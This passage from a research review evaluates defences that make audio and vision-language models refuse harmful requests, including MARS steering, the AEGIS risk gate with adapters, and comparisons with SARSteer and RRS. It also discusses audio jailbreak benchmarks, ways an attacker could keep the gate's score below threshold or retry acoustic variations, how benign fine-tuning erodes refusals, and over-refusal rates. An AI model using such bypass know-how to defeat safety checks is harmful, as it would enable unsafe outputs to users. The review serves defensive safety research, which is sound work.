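$$h'=\begin{cases}h+r\,d&\text{if }(h-\mu_0)^{\top}d>0,\\ h&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the corrected activation to the average activation for accepted text or the average for refused text, whichever is nearer. Unlike SARSteer, MARS therefore leaves an input unchanged if it appears harmless. It also steers only one layer, which the researchers choose using text prompts and the coloured images.

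The table gives the percentage of unsafe images refused, followed by the percentage of harmless images refused.

| Model | No steering | MARS | Without subtracting the offset | At every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 / 0.1 | 43.3 / 1.3 | 26.4 / 4.0 | 0.8 / 1.1 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 68.1 / 7.3 | 97.1 / 99.2 | 0.6 / 1.3 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 10.3 | 72.8 / 63.9 | 75.5 / 12.2 |

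Steering every layer nearly eliminated refusals in Gemma 3 and Molmo2. In InternVL 3.5, it kept refusals high but cut accuracy on a general test from 36.5% to 18.0%. These results are a reason to compare SARSteer's all-layer steering with steering at a single layer, although MARS uses much larger steps than SARSteer. MARS itself preserved general accuracy in four of the five models, but in Qwen3.5 accuracy on the same test fell from 35.6% to 24.5%.

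The method also worked on video, raising Qwen3-VL's refusals of unsafe requests from 28.8% to 88.2%. Foo and Lee found that a direction fitted on text works on spoken requests, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show whether harmless speech has a misleading offset of its own. A developer could estimate that offset from neutral recordings. Silent recordings might be too different from speech to use for this, and neutral sentences in only one voice could make the correction depend on that voice.

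## AEGIS: detecting harm in middle layers and intervening in later ones

SARSteer adds the same vector to every request, harmful or not. AEGIS, which Liao and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates how likely a request is to be harmful and intervenes only if the estimate is high. It makes the estimate from a middle layer of the backbone and intervenes in later layers. Liao and colleagues chose this design because they think audio models recognise the harm in many jailbreaks but fail to refuse. AEGIS prevents nearly all unsafe answers in most of their tests, but the evidence that the models recognise the harm is much weaker.

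### Requests that the models wrongly answered

Liao and colleagues compared harmful recordings that got an unsafe answer with harmless recordings that got a safe one. At each backbone layer, they trained a linear probe on the vector at the last prompt position and measured its AUROC on held-out recordings. The model had answered every harmful request in this set, so the probe can't score well by detecting an upcoming refusal.

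They also measured what they call refusal tendency. They used the logit lens to convert each layer's vectors into token probabilities, added up the probabilities of tokens that typically open a refusal, and averaged the total over every step of the answer.

In Qwen2-Audio, AUROC rose in the middle and late layers while refusal tendency stayed near zero. Liao and colleagues report a similar pattern in five other models and call it the risk-to-refusal gap.

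Part of this gap comes from selecting only requests that the model had answered, which meant refusal tendency had to be low by the final layer. Averaging over tokens lowers it further. If refusal openers have a probability of 1 at the first token of a 100-token refusal and 0.01 at each of the others, the average is only about 0.02. The measure does respond to refusals, since it rose sharply in late layers once AEGIS was active, but a low value is weak evidence about what happens at the start of an answer.

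The two measurements also differ in sensitivity, because a trained probe can find signals that the logit lens misses. A fairer comparison would use a second probe, trained to distinguish refused harmful requests from answered ones.

### The gate and the adapters

AEGIS has two trained parts. The first is a risk gate, a small non-linear network that reads the last prompt position at one middle layer. If $h_{\ell_g}$ is the vector there and $f_\theta$ is the network, the risk score is

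$$g=\sigma\big(f_\theta(h_{\ell_g})\big),$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Liao and colleagues choose the layer separately for each model, using the linear probes.

The second part is a set of LoRA adapters in later layers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small trainable update to a model whose own weights stay fixed. At each chosen layer, the update is

$$h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha\,g\,B_\ell A_\ell h_\ell,$$

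where $A_\ell$ compresses the vector to a few numbers, $B_\ell$ expands them again, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. In the simplest case, $A_\ell$ measures the coordinate along one direction $a$, and $B_\ell$ adds a multiple of another direction $b$. The update is then $\alpha g(a^\top h_\ell)b$. With $\alpha=1$ and a coordinate of 4, a risk score of 0.95 adds 3.8 units of $b$, while a score of 0.05 would add 0.2. This resembles steering, except that training determines the directions and the request affects the amount.

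During inference, the adapters stay off for requests that score below a threshold. For requests above it, AEGIS raises $\alpha$ step by step until the output meets a preset refusal criterion. A flagged request should therefore almost always end in a refusal, so the results depend mainly on which requests the gate flags. A useful comparison would keep the gate but replace the adapters with a fixed refusal message. Liao and colleagues don't report that comparison or how long the repeated scaling takes.

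They train both parts together with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\mathrm{BCE}(g,z)+0.01\,g.$$

The first term trains the model to produce the target response. The second is the cross-entropy between the risk score and the label $z$, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The third is meant to keep the gate from activating unnecessarily, but it barely changes the score. For a request that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, the second term alone is minimized at a score of 0.5, and adding the third lowers that to about 0.4975. Whether the gate stays inactive on harmless requests therefore depends mostly on the harmless examples in its training data.

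### Results on six models

Liao and colleagues tested AEGIS on three collections of audio jailbreaks, using 1,490 recordings from AJailBench, 946 from JALMBench and 1,364 dialogues from SACRED-Bench. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. AEGIS reduced the average share of unsafe answers across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark from 17.9% to 0.4% when its training data included other recordings from the test benchmark. When they left that benchmark out of training, the average was 2.6%.

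The held-out average is low, but results differ greatly between models. The table gives percentages for four of them, first without AEGIS and then with it. For the three jailbreak benchmarks, the second figure comes from the held-out test. The last column shows how often the models refuse harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words.

| Model | AJailBench, unsafe | JALMBench, unsafe | SACRED-Bench, unsafe | Harmless questions refused |
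|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.9 / 0.1 | 16.9 / 7.5 | 17.2 / 0.0 | 10.8 / 20.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 12.55 / 0.8 | 16.7 / 0.8 | 42.45 / 0.0 | 36.8 / 42.1 |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 7.2 / 4.0 | 4.4 / 2.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 26.8 / 28.1 |
| Voxtral Small | 18.9 / 10.3 | 22.8 / 13.2 | 26.4 / 0.4 | 3.2 / 12.8 |

On AJailBench and JALMBench, Ultravox and Voxtral Small still gave more than half as many unsafe answers as before. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless questions, rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the six models with all benchmarks in training, and by 6.9 in the held-out setting. Liao and colleagues call the increase marginal, but the starting average was 16.9%, so over-refusal rose by more than a third. In Voxtral Small, it quadrupled in the held-out setting.

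The unsafe rates also depend on the judge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced SACRED-Bench in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*. They counted 96.5% of Qwen2-Audio's answers to the dialogues as harmful, compared with 42.45% in the AEGIS tests. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the original harmful prompt and the intended harmful answer. Llama Guard may miss harm that is clear only from the recorded conversation, though the studies could also differ in other ways.

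An ablation on Qwen2-Audio indicates that the late-layer adapters can produce refusals without the gate, which mainly serves to leave most harmless requests unchanged. When the gate is removed, the adapters act on every request. Unsafe answers remain at or below 2.2% on each held-out benchmark, but refusals of harmless questions rise by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 with the gate. A third version, with adapters in every layer, performs much like the ungated one.

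### Comparison with other defences

Liao and colleagues also compared AEGIS, in its held-out form, with six other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The first three result columns show the percentage of unsafe answers, and the last shows the percentage-point change in refusals of harmless XSTest questions.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 16.70 | 42.45 | 0 |
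| Defensive written prompt | 9.73 | 26.96 | 33.94 | +12.0 |
| RRS | 11.61 | 26.32 | 38.71 | +11.3 |
| OmniSteer | 12.21 | 17.02 | 42.96 | +0.8 |
| ALMGuard | 13.09 | 22.73 | 43.55 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.43 | 6.13 | 26.91 | +41.6 |
| Transcription first | 12.15 | 31.09 | 3.17 | +1.4 |
| AEGIS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | +5.3 |

SARSteer, which steers along a vector from a written refusal, is the only other defence that substantially reduces unsafe answers on all three benchmarks. However, it caused far more over-refusal here than in tests by its developers, Lin and colleagues. They report a balanced refusal rate of 79.95% for Qwen2-Audio, which implies that the model refused at most 40.1% of harmless questions. It refused 21.6% without steering, so SARSteer added at most 18.5 percentage points.

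RRS shows a similar discrepancy. It fine-tunes a model so that its representations of harmful questions move towards those that produce "I", a common first token of refusals, and its representations of harmless questions move away from them. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), over-refusal rose by only 0.88% on average across three Qwen audio models.

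A change in training data might explain both discrepancies. Lin and colleagues made their harmless examples by rewriting harmful questions. Yang, Qu and colleagues did the same, pairing a question about teaching a dog to kill cats with one about teaching it to befriend them. They also found, in a separate experiment with supervised fine-tuning, that such pairs reduced over-refusal by an average of 6.19% while keeping safety similar. Liao and colleagues retrained SARSteer and RRS on AEGIS's data, in which harmful and harmless recordings come from different sources. Their comparison may therefore underestimate how well the two defences work with the data they were designed for.

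In the transcription baseline, Whisper large-v3 transcribes the recording before Qwen2-Audio responds. This nearly eliminates unsafe answers to the SACRED-Bench dialogues, which suggests that the model refuses many of these requests when it receives the words as text. But unsafe answers on JALMBench almost double, possibly because transcription clarifies requests the model had misunderstood. None of the six alternatives runs a separate text safety classifier on the transcript, although that is one of the simplest ways to build a monitor.

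### Did the models recognise the harm?

The probes show that the harmful and harmless recordings differ in the middle layers, but the recordings also differ in many ways besides harm. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), which introduced AJailBench, describes recordings made with 118 Google Cloud voices and notes that some automatically generated prompts contain scrambled words, which the speech synthesiser spells out letter by letter. Recordings from the other main sources differ too.

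| Recordings | Label | Speech | Form of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJailBench | Harmful | Google Cloud voices with four accents | Jailbreak prompts |
| SACRED-Bench | Harmful | ChatTTS, two speakers | Dialogue with a written question about it |
| JailbreakBench and general instructions | Harmless, for training | Synthesiser not named | Ordinary prompts |
| XSTest | Harmless, for testing | Qwen3-TTS | Ordinary questions with alarming words |

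The SACRED-Bench dialogues could make up most of the probe's harmful examples. Liao and colleagues don't give the proportions, but multiplying Qwen2-Audio's unsafe rate on each benchmark by the benchmark's size gives about 187 successful jailbreaks from AJailBench, 158 from JALMBench and 579 from SACRED-Bench. If the probe used all of them, 63% of its harmful examples would be dialogues. It could then achieve a high AUROC largely by detecting a second speaker or the written question that accompanies the recording.

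Recordings from different sources can be told apart by voice alone. Roh and colleagues plotted WavLM vectors and found that harmful recordings from one synthesiser formed a tight cluster apart from natural harmless speech, which they attribute to traces of speech synthesis. Whisper vectors overlapped heavily in the same kind of plot, but a two-dimensional plot can hide a linear boundary.

The over-refusal test is some evidence that the gate does more than detect alarming words. XSTest's harmless questions contain many such words, yet refusals of them rose by only 5.3 points in Qwen2-Audio. The test is weaker evidence about voices, because Liao and colleagues don't name the synthesiser they used for the harmless training recordings, and it may be the one used for the test recordings. XSTest's harmless prompts are also short, direct questions, so a gate that had learned to detect the elaborate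 format of a jailbreak would pass too.

AEGIS stopped nearly all the unsafe answers on SACRED-Bench, even though its training data contained no harmful dialogues from that benchmark. The gate may have learned a general signal of harm, or it may have flagged the dialogues because they were unlike its harmless training examples. SACRED-Bench includes 400 harmless control recordings, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues made them to match the benchmark's overlapping sounds, not its dialogues.

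### A matched control

Giving each successful jailbreak a harmless counterpart would separate these explanations. The counterpart would keep the same synthesiser, voices, format and written prompt, and change only the few words that make the request harmful. Researchers would first apply the existing gate to these pairs without retraining it. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the gate relied on differences between sources. They would then train new probes on the pairs at every layer, keeping both members of each pair in the same data split. If AUROC still rose in the middle layers, the content of the requests would be a much more likely explanation.

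Lin and colleagues' reworded questions are a starting point for such a dataset. Foo and Lee also use one voice for both classes, but their harmless prompts are generated from templates, which shows why the phrasing must match too. As a quick preliminary test, researchers could synthesise XSTest's unsafe prompts in the same Qwen3-TTS voices and check whether the gate separates them from the harmless ones.

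Success on matched pairs would show that the models encode information about harm, but not that they use it. Text models provide some evidence of a gap between detection and refusal. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive "danger margin" at layer 20 of a text model but still ended in a harmful answer. *SafeDepth* also changed how individual later layers were used, and in six combinations of prompt and layer this turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer, according to both of its evaluators. For an audio model, researchers could change the proposed harm signal at the gate's layer and test whether the model's judgement of the request changes. They should measure this judgement separately from refusal, because text models can represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions.

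### Attacks aimed at the defence

Liao and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, in which an attacker knows about a defence and tries to get around it. AEGIS could be vulnerable because one score controls the whole intervention. If an attacker kept that score below the threshold, the adapters would never switch on, and the original model would answer.

Average unsafe rates can also understate the risk from someone who keeps trying. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) finds serious worst-case weaknesses when attackers try many acoustic variations of a request. If each attempt had a 0.8% chance of success, the held-out rate for Qwen2-Audio on AJailBench, then 50 independent attempts would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because repeated attempts with the same request would not be independent. The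 paper also finds that current defences face a trade-off between robustness and usefulness on harmless requests.

### Losing refusals through ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless spoken questions can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody is attacking it, Roh and colleagues reported in April 2026. Of the three models they tested, Kimi-Audio changed most. After training on harmless recordings selected for their similarity to harmful ones, it gave harmful answers to 87.1% of spoken AdvBench prompts, up from 4.6%. Training on randomly selected harmless recordings also raised the rate in most conditions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, the rate rose from 0.2% to between 5.2% and 12.3%, depending on the amount of data.

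To examine the cause, they measured how far the models' vectors extended along a refusal direction, the average vector for refused prompts minus the average for answered ones. This distance fell sharply in layers 20 to 26 of both models they examined. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on a quarter of the recordings, selected by the meaning of their words, reduced it from about 310 to 37 at layer 26.

The Qwen2.5-Omni result is fragile because the original model refused 519 of the 520 prompts and answered only one. The direction is therefore

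$$r=\frac{1}{519}\sum_{x\in\mathcal R}h_x-h_{\text{answered}},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of refused prompts. Anything unusual about the single answered prompt, such as its subject or length, becomes part of the direction. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40 prompts. If prompts vary to a similar degree in both models, the random error in an average of 40 is about a sixth of the error in a single example.

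Roh and colleagues acknowledge the small groups but argue that the directions still distinguish models with different rates of harmful answers. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the refusal signal doesn't perfectly track those rates. Fine-tuning on transcripts of the same quarter left a slightly stronger signal than fine-tuning on the recordings (about 42 versus 37), yet it produced more harmful answers (16.4% versus 9.4%). They also don't report the signal for harmless prompts. If it fell equally for those, the drop might be a general shift in the model's vectors rather than a specific loss of refusal.

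Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still detect harm but stop refusing. However, they trained no harm probe on the fine-tuned models, so they inferred the continued detection without measuring it. The speech encoders were frozen, but fine-tuning could alter every backbone layer, including the middle ones where spoken intent becomes readable, so the backbone may no longer interpret the encoders' output in the same way. Scores on a general reasoning test changed little, from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 0.7, but that test does not measure harm detection.

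The best evidence that the models could still detect harm after fine-tuning comes from tests with a written system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests. With this prompt, the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench fell to at most 0.6% in all three models, including one version of Kimi-Audio that had previously given them 65.6% of the time. The models may have needed to recognise harm to follow the instruction, but they could also have started refusing almost everything. Roh and colleagues report no over-refusal test with the prompt.

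A direct test would run the original model's harm probe on the fine-tuned model with matched recordings, then train a new probe in case the representation had moved. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar check on three text models, using probes for moral content. Removing a refusal direction reduced refusals of held-out harmful prompts from 57.5% to zero in OLMo, from 100% to zero in Qwen, and from 90% to 47.5% in Llama, while the probes remained 100% accurate. An equivalent test on fine-tuned audio models would also show whether a gate like the one in AEGIS still works after a developer retrains the backbone.
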